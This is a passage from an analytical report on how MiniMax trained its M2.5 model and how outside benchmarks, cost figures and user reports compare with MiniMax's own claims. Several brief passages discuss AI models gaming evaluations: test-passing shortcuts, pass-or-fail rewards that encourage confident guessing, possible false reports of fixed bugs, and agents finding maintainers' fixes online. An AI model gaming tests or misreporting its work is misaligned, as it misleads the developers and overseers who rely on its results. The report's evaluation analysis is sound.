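The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on tasks that included a text-based household simulation, a simulated online shop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. To compare the algorithms fairly, they started with imitation, penalised badly formatted output, limited how far the model could drift from its starting point and then searched for settings under which each algorithm was stable. They concluded that "tolerant" clipping, in which they include CISPO, leads training to collapse, while clipping by whole sequences keeps it stable.

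One possible reason is that CISPO keeps lowering the probability of a token from a failed rollout after that probability has halved, whereas PPO stops, as the earlier comparison showed. An agent fails often early in training, and a change in one step alters every later step.

The version of CISPO in this test may also have differed from MiniMax's. The formula in *ARLArena* gives the ratio a lower limit as well as a cap, while MiniMax sets no effective lower limit. With a lower limit of 0.8, for example, a token that has fallen to a tenth of its old probability would count with a weight of 0.8, instead of the 0.1 it would get from MiniMax's version. If the test used a limit like this, it would have pushed unlikely tokens down much harder than MiniMax's version does.

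The two independent studies suggest opposite conclusions about whether CISPO was the better choice for M2.5. Khatri and colleagues' study is larger, and its main recipe also worked on a mixture-of-experts model, but its tasks were unlike M2.5's. *ARLArena* used tasks closer to M2.5's, but its model had less than half of M2.5's active parameters and a small fraction of its total parameters. MiniMax has since used CISPO for M4, so the algorithm evidently works at scale, but that doesn't show that GSPO would have worked worse. Neither study measured whether CISPO makes a model work faster or plan better.

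### Penalising tokens and turns

The closest thing to an ablation of M2.5's completion-time reward is an experiment that MiniMax ran for M4. According to 雷峰网, MiniMax was concerned that if it penalised only reasoning tokens, an agent might write less on each turn but make more tool calls and need more corrections. For M4, MiniMax therefore penalised both reasoning tokens and turns.

The first row below repeats the earlier calendar bug example, with 63 model calls. The other two rows use invented numbers to show what each penalty might do.

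| | Model calls | Output per call | Total output | All tokens, including rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 63 | 600 | 37,800 | 3.52 million |
| Penalty on tokens only | 80 | 450 | 36,000 | 4.87 million |
| Penalty on tokens and turns | 48 | 630 | 30,240 | 2.25 million |

With a penalty on tokens only, output falls by 5 percent, but the agent reads its history 17 more times and the total rises by 38 percent. With both penalties, output falls by 20 percent and the total by 36 percent.

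The real experiment used DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. 雷峰网 reports that the joint penalty cut total output by about 20 percent and clearly reduced the number of turns, while each turn contained more. Performance improved at several levels of reasoning effort, so the penalty apparently didn't reduce accuracy. The article doesn't give the scores, the number of turns or the baseline for the 20 percent. The context suggests the baseline is a model penalised for tokens only, but it could be a model with no penalty.

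MiniMax also changed its measure of length to compare each rollout with others in its group. With a penalty that stops rising at 50,000 tokens, rollouts of 60,000, 90,000 and 200,000 tokens would all receive the maximum penalty, and the model would learn nothing from comparing their lengths. Under the group comparison, the shortest of the three still does better than the longest. A completion-time reward with a single reference time has the same weakness on long tasks, and comparing times within a group would fix it.

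The time a rollout takes already reflects its tokens and turns to some extent, because more of either makes it slower. Only a reward for time encourages parallel work, but token and turn counts have the advantage of being unaffected by busy servers.

Yu and colleagues limited the time for each rollout rather than the number of turns, because scaffolds define a turn differently and Codex doesn't offer a turn limit. Those differences are a reason to base a reward on time in a system like Forge, which trains through hundreds of scaffold types, although MiniMax could also count the model calls that pass through its gateway.

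A time limit can reward speed, depending on how the system scores rollouts that exceed it. Suppose a careful method succeeds in 80 percent of the attempts it finishes but runs out of time in a quarter of all attempts. If timeouts count as failures, its average reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is lower than that of a hasty method that succeeds in 70 percent of all attempts. If the system discards timeouts, as Yu and colleagues did, the careful method averages 0.8 and scores higher than the hasty one. MiniMax doesn't explain how Forge treats timeouts, so some of M2.5's speed could have come from counting them as failures and not from the completion-time reward.

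Results from mathematics also suggest that a penalty on length needn't reduce accuracy. Khatri and colleagues found that length penalties mainly change how quickly training approaches its maximum accuracy and have little effect on that maximum. However, their models answered in a single response, so they couldn't replace reasoning with extra tool calls.

A model can be slow even when the penalty works. A reviewer who tried MiniMax M4 for the Chinese site Huxiu complained that it thought too much and reported that it often took ten minutes or more to make a web page. M4 might have been even slower without the penalty, but one person's experience isn't enough to tell.

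The M4 experiment shows that a reward for efficiency can change how an agent works without lowering its scores, which makes it more plausible that M2.5's reward had an effect. It can't show how large that effect was, because M4 is a much larger model and MiniMax varied penalties on tokens and turns, not a reward for time. None of these experiments directly rewarded wall-clock time or parallel tool calls.

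### Twenty-eight specialists in place of one mixture

MiniMax trained M2.5 on several domains together so that progress in one wouldn't erase abilities in another. For M4, according to 雷峰网, it trained separate specialists on 28 tracks in at least seven domains, all starting from the same supervised fine-tuned model. Each track had its own tasks, environments and reward rules. MiniMax then combined the specialists' abilities in a single model.

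The method for combining them is called Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation. Suppose the combined model, known as the student, attempts the calendar bug. It works through the task in its own way, and the software specialist then scores each token by how likely it would have been to output the same one in the same context. In the usual form of this method, the learning signal for a token is

$$d_t=\log\pi_{\text{expert}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

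where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the context before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 20 percent and the specialist gives it 40 percent, the signal is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 50 percent and the specialist only 5 percent, the signal is −2.30.

This differs from the imitation described in the previous section, where a model copies finished trajectories from a teacher. Here, the student gets feedback on situations that its own mistakes lead to, which a skilled teacher might never enter. The feedback covers every token, which avoids much of the credit assignment problem. The specialist doesn't have to run the environment again, which saves compute.

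MiniMax reduced compute further by training first on only the opening part of each trajectory, then lengthening it once the student had learned that part. On DeepSWE and two other benchmarks, this took about 40 percent of the GPU-hours needed for training on full trajectories, and the student scored close to or slightly above the specialists it combined.

One reason 雷峰网 gives for the separate tracks is that different tasks and reward rules interfere with each other, which would also have been a problem for M2.5's mixed training. But the article describes no experiment comparing specialists with one model trained on everything using the same amount of compute, so the change is only suggestive evidence against M2.5's approach. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, and its progress still followed a predictable curve. However, those are only two domains, and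 a program can check the answers in both.

Scale is at least as good an explanation. Separate tracks can run at the same time on different clusters, which helps a company that has to combine several kinds of chip to train so large a model. MiniMax can also add a track without repeating the others. M2.5 had less to gain from this because it was smaller. MiniMax hasn't abandoned joint training altogether. It moved the trial and error into separate runs, but M4's final student still has to learn all the domains in one set of parameters.

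Separate tracks also make it easier to reward efficiency. MiniMax can penalise turns in software engineering, where they add cost, without applying the same rule to mathematics problems that the model answers in a single turn.

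## Outside tests of the released model and reports from its use

The experiments in the previous section trained other models, but anyone can run M2.5 itself. Outside testers have found it capable, but it scores lower in a simple scaffold than in MiniMax's own tests, and lower still on newly collected bugs.

### MiniMax's scores and settings

When MiniMax launched M2.5, it highlighted scores of 80.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 51.3 percent on Multi-SWE-bench (bug fixing in several programming languages) and 76.3 percent on the search benchmark BrowseComp. It ran both software tests in Claude Code, replaced the default system prompt and averaged four runs. The BrowseComp score depends on the history resets described in the section on Forge.

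Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck, but the score still depends on the test settings. On Terminal-Bench 2, where an agent works by typing commands, MiniMax corrected the container files of some tasks, gave every task eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and set a two-hour time limit. It also reran tasks that ended with an empty response. These choices are reasonable, because failures caused by a broken machine don't measure the model's ability, but they can raise the score. If 4 percent of attempts ended with an empty response and half of the reruns succeeded, the score would rise by 2 percentage points.

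MiniMax later used a different scaffold for this benchmark. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports 51.7 percent for M2.5 and 65.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax took some rivals' scores from other companies' reports, so the settings may not match.

### The same bugs in a simpler scaffold

The team behind SWE-bench runs the Bash Only leaderboard, which compares models on equal terms by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which they type commands. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that on this leaderboard M2.5 fixed 75.8 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.6 fixed 75.6 percent. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, uses the same scaffold but gives M2.5 74.2 percent and Opus 4.6 78.2 percent.

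M2.5 therefore fixed 22 fewer of the 500 bugs in one outside test, and 30 fewer in the other, than in MiniMax's own test. This doesn't mean that MiniMax misreported its result, because its own scores for M2.5 also varied, from 80.2 percent in Claude Code to 76.1 percent in OpenCode. The lower score is close to the SWE-bench team's figure. The two outside results also differ by eight bugs, so chance and small differences in settings matter too.

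Nebius' *SWE-rebench*, which introduces another software benchmark, lists reasons why scaffolds change scores: prompts, available tools and extra computing during the test. For example, one scaffold might tell the agent to run the calendar library's full test suite before finishing. The agent would then notice that its leap-year repair had broken something else. Without that instruction, the same model might stop before finding the problem.

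A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always raise a model's score. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 fixed 82.6 percent of the bugs when run in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4 percent in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. MiniMax's 80.2 percent is best read as what M2.5 can do with a scaffold and prompt that MiniMax chose. The outside scores are better for comparing M2.5 with other models.

### Outside measurements of speed and cost

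Vals AI also tested M2.1 and M2.7 and recorded how long each model took. These times are the closest outside check on MiniMax's report that M2.5 takes 27 percent less time per bug than M2.1.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Average time per bug | Average cost per bug | Fixed among the 42 bugs rated at 1–4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.1 | 74.8% | 6 min 26 s | $0.44 | 40% |
| M2.5 | 74.2% | 6 min 43 s | $0.46 | 38% |
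| M2.7 | 73.8% | 14 min 46 s | $0.47 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 5 min 51 s | $1.22 | 43% |

M2.5 fixed three fewer bugs than M2.1, which is not a meaningful difference in accuracy, and took 17 seconds longer. It also cost slightly more at the same prices, so it probably didn't use fewer tokens.

Vals AI doesn't give the servers' output speeds, and a slower server could have hidden some improvement. With MiniMax's full 27 percent saving, M2.5 would have taken about 4 minutes 41 seconds at M2.1's server speed. If M2.5 ran at 50 tokens a second and M2.1 at 60, that time could have risen to at most 5 minutes 37 seconds, still more than a minute below the measured time. Busy servers might explain the remaining gap, but M2.5 probably didn't achieve the full saving on this scaffold.

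One possible reason is parallel tool calling, which MiniMax credits for part of the speedup. Mini-SWE-agent offers only one tool, the command line, so it gives a model fewer chances to run several tools at once. M2.5 could therefore be faster than M2.1 in Claude Code but not in mini-SWE-agent.

Better task decomposition should help most on long repairs, but M2.5 fixed only 16 of the 42 long repairs in the table's last column, and M2.1 fixed 17. A long bug fix may offer little work to divide up, however, so building an application is a better test of planning. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, ranked M2.5 fourth on its own index. According to mlabonne, Graham Neubig of OpenHands noted that M2.5 did particularly well on long tasks such as developing applications from scratch. That fits MiniMax's claim, but it doesn't show whether better planning produced the result.

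Artificial Analysis reported the number of output tokens alone, which MiniMax didn't publish. It found that M2.5 generated about 56 million tokens across the tests in its Intelligence Index, compared with about 58 million for M2.1. Artificial Analysis called this no material change, while M2.5's overall score rose by 2 points. M2.5 used fewer tokens than some rivals, such as GLM-4.7, which generated about 167 million to reach the same score. But the index mixes agent tasks with science and knowledge questions, so shorter reasoning on one kind could offset longer reasoning on another.

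Efficiency didn't keep improving in the next release, M2.7. That model generated about 87 million output tokens on the same index, 55 percent more than M2.5, and scored 8 points higher. If MiniMax kept the completion-time reward for M2.7, the reward didn't prevent longer reasoning, perhaps because the extra reasoning helped the model succeed more often.

Outside tests support MiniMax's claim of low cost more clearly. SWE-rebench (2026), Nebius's leaderboard, lists an average cost per bug of $0.13 for M2.5 and $1.12 for Opus 4.6. M2.5 therefore cost about 12 percent as much as Opus, close to the 10 percent MiniMax claims. M2.5 used 2.33 million tokens per bug, 79 percent more than Opus, so its savings came entirely from a much lower price per token.

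The ratio on Vals AI's leaderboard is 38 percent, and caching probably explains most of the difference. About 90 percent of M2.5's tokens on SWE-rebench came from the cache. Vals AI's cost for M2.1 works out to about $0.31 per million tokens, close to the full input price of $0.30, which suggests that Vals AI received no cache discount.

### Fresh bugs and leaked answers

Another weakness of SWE-bench Verified is that its answers are public. Its 500 bugs come from 12 open-source Python projects, with 231 from the web framework Django. A model's pre-training data may include the repaired code, so the model could reproduce a fix without working out the cause of the bug. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without any intention to cheat.

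Training on similar tasks can have a related effect, because SWE-bench's bugs and many of MiniMax's environments both come from public pull requests. A model that practised on hundreds of other Django repairs would learn Django's structure and conventions. This is real knowledge, but it would raise the benchmark score more than it would help with an unfamiliar project.

SWE-rebench reduces both effects by collecting new problems from active repositories. Its February 2026 set contains 57 problems from 46 repositories. M2.5 fixed 54.6 percent of them on average, compared with 65.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 51.9 percent for M2.7.

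New bugs could be harder than old ones, so M2.5's lower score on them isn't by itself evidence of contamination. Comparing its drop with other models' drops is more informative. The first column below comes from the SWE-bench team's run and the second from SWE-rebench.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh bugs, February 2026 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8 | 52.5 | 23.3 |
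| **MiniMax M2.5** | **75.8** | **54.6** | **21.2** |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 58.5 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 60.0 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8 | 60.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8 | 64.4 | 8.4 |

Six of the eight models lost between 8 and 13 points, while M2.5 lost 21. This suggests that M2.5 has an unusually large advantage on SWE-bench Verified, which could come from leaked answers, practice on the same projects or a strength in that style of bug. The scores in the table are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

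The evidence is also weak, because M2.5's additional loss of about 10 points is only six problems. SWE-rebench gives a margin of ±2.05 points for M2.5, but this seems to cover only variation between runs. A different set of 57 problems could easily shift the score by 6 or 7 points. The two leaderboards also use different scaffolds, and some models had different reasoning settings.

Some of the February problems may predate M2.5's release on the 12th, but they would have had little time to enter its training data. A bigger concern is that even a new problem can be an unfair test. In the talk *SWE-rebench*, Nebius researcher Badertdinov (2026) adds three requirements: fair tests, controlled retries and blocked access to existing solutions. An agent with web access, for instance, could find the maintainers' fix online. For its February tests, SWE-rebench turned off web search in Claude Code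 and Codex. For some tasks, it also began to supply the names of functions that the tests call, so that a correct solution wouldn't fail just because it used a different name.

### Two office tests with different scales

MiniMax reported a 59.0 percent average win rate for M2.5 on GDPval-MM, its internal test of office work. In its technical report three months later, it listed a score of 35.0 for the same model on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs. Both tests use OpenAI's public GDPval tasks, but their scores measure different things.

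On GDPval-MM, a language model compares M2.5's complete trajectory with another model's on the same task and decides whether M2.5's is better, equal or worse. It judges the steps the agent took as well as the finished document. MiniMax describes the opponents only as "mainstream models", so M2.5 could reach 59 percent by narrowly beating strong models or by easily beating weak ones.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (2026) covers 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each model works in the same scaffold, with a command line and web access, and judges compare two models' results without knowing which model produced which. Artificial Analysis converts these comparisons into Elo ratings, which reflect the strength of a model's opponents as well as its number of wins. GPT-5.1 without reasoning has a fixed rating of 1000. M2.5 had a rating of 1212 in March 2026, plus or minus about 30 points.

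The 35.0 is almost certainly a rescaled Elo rating. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a conversion for a later office test, which subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. Artificial Analysis put M2.5 at 1203 later in March, and

$$\frac{1203-500}{2000}=0.35$$

or 35 on a scale of 100. The same formula reproduces MiniMax's figures for the other five models in its table to within half a point. A score of 35.0 therefore doesn't mean that M2.5 won 35 percent of its comparisons.

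To compare the tests, we can turn the ratings into expected win rates instead. In the standard Elo system, a model rated $R$ beats an opponent rated $R_{\text{opp}}$ with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opp}}-R)/400}}$$

MiniMax's release material compares M2.5 with five rival models on other benchmarks. Their GDPval-AA ratings from March, in reasoning mode, imply these win rates for M2.5:

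| Opponent | Rating | Expected win rate for M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1201 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1276 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1400 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1462 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1606 | 9% |

The average is 29 percent, about half the 59.0 percent MiniMax reported. If MiniMax used these opponents, its judge favoured M2.5 much more than Artificial Analysis's comparisons did. The credit for conduct, the scaffold or the way MiniMax counts ties could explain some of the gap. MiniMax may also have chosen weaker opponents, and then the results needn't conflict. Either way, MiniMax's figure isn't good evidence that M2.5 matched the best models of early 2026 at office work.

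GDPval-AA supports MiniMax's claim that M2.5 improved. M2.5's rating is 122 points above M2.1's 1090, which implies that it would win about two-thirds of comparisons between them. Part of that gain could come from training on the same public tasks, if MiniMax was already using them by then.

### Wrong answers and careless work

M2.5 is more likely than M2.1 to guess when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declines, among those it doesn't answer correctly. That rate rose from 67 percent for M2.1 to 88 percent for M2.5, while accuracy rose from 22 to 25 percent. Out of 100 questions, M2.1 would get about 22 right and 52 wrong and decline 26, while M2.5 would get about 25 right and 66 wrong and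 decline 9.

A pass-or-fail reward could teach this habit, because a guess sometimes earns 1 while declining to answer earns 0. But the original M2's rate was 89 percent and M2.7's was 34 percent, so reinforcement learning in Forge doesn't inevitably cause it. The test covers only factual questions, so it doesn't measure how often M2.5 wrongly reports that it has fixed a bug.

Pass rates don't measure test gaming either, because a shortcut that passes the tests counts as a repair. To find out how often M2.5 takes such shortcuts, researchers would have to read its code changes or run them against additional tests.

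Benchmarks can also miss mistakes that matter to users. The day after the release, mlabonne wrote that early reports from OpenHands described M2.5 as strong but occasionally sloppy. It sometimes pushed code to the wrong branch (the wrong working copy of a project) or missed formatting instructions. A correct leap-year fix on the wrong branch would pass tests of the code itself but could create work for the calendar library's developers. A training reward based only on those tests would not penalize the mistake.

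In mlabonne's opinion, the model wasn't consistent enough for production work. Such an early report shows that certain faults occur, but not how often. SWE-rebench provides a rough measure of consistency because it counts the problems a model solves at least once in five attempts. M2.5 succeeded in 86 percent of attempts on the problems it solved at least once. The corresponding figures were 93 percent for Opus 4.6 and 87 percent for GPT-5.2.

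### Use at MiniMax and elsewhere

MiniMax said at launch that M2.5 was autonomously completing 30 percent of the company's tasks, in areas including research, sales and finance, and generating 80 percent of newly committed code. These figures suggest that employees found the model useful, since a person or process had to accept the code before it entered a project.

But MiniMax doesn't define a task or explain how it measured the code. If it counted lines, M2.5 could account for 80 percent of the code but much less of the difficult work, for example by writing 800 lines of tests and routine setup while an engineer writes the 200 lines that decide how a feature works. MiniMax also doesn't say how much of the code people corrected, or what share M2.1 had written before.

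M2.5's success inside MiniMax may not carry over to other companies. If MiniMax did train the model on its own tasks and workspaces, M2.5 should do better at MiniMax than at a company with different tools and habits.

Public usage figures are even weaker evidence of quality. The model's Hugging Face page shows 605,261 downloads in one month, which indicates wide interest, but one developer or automated system can download a model many times, and a download doesn't show that anyone finished a job with it. MiniMax also reported at the launch that users had built more than 10,000 "Experts", reusable setups for particular tasks, in its agent product, though many of them presumably predate M2.5.

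As of December 2026, M2.5 is far behind the leading models. On Vals AI's final SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, from September, Claude Opus 5 fixed 97.0 percent of the bugs. DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed 96.4 percent at $0.10 per bug, and was faster and cheaper than M2.5. Artificial Analysis now lists M2.5 as deprecated and suggests M2.7 instead. MiniMax calls M4 the most intelligent model it has trained.
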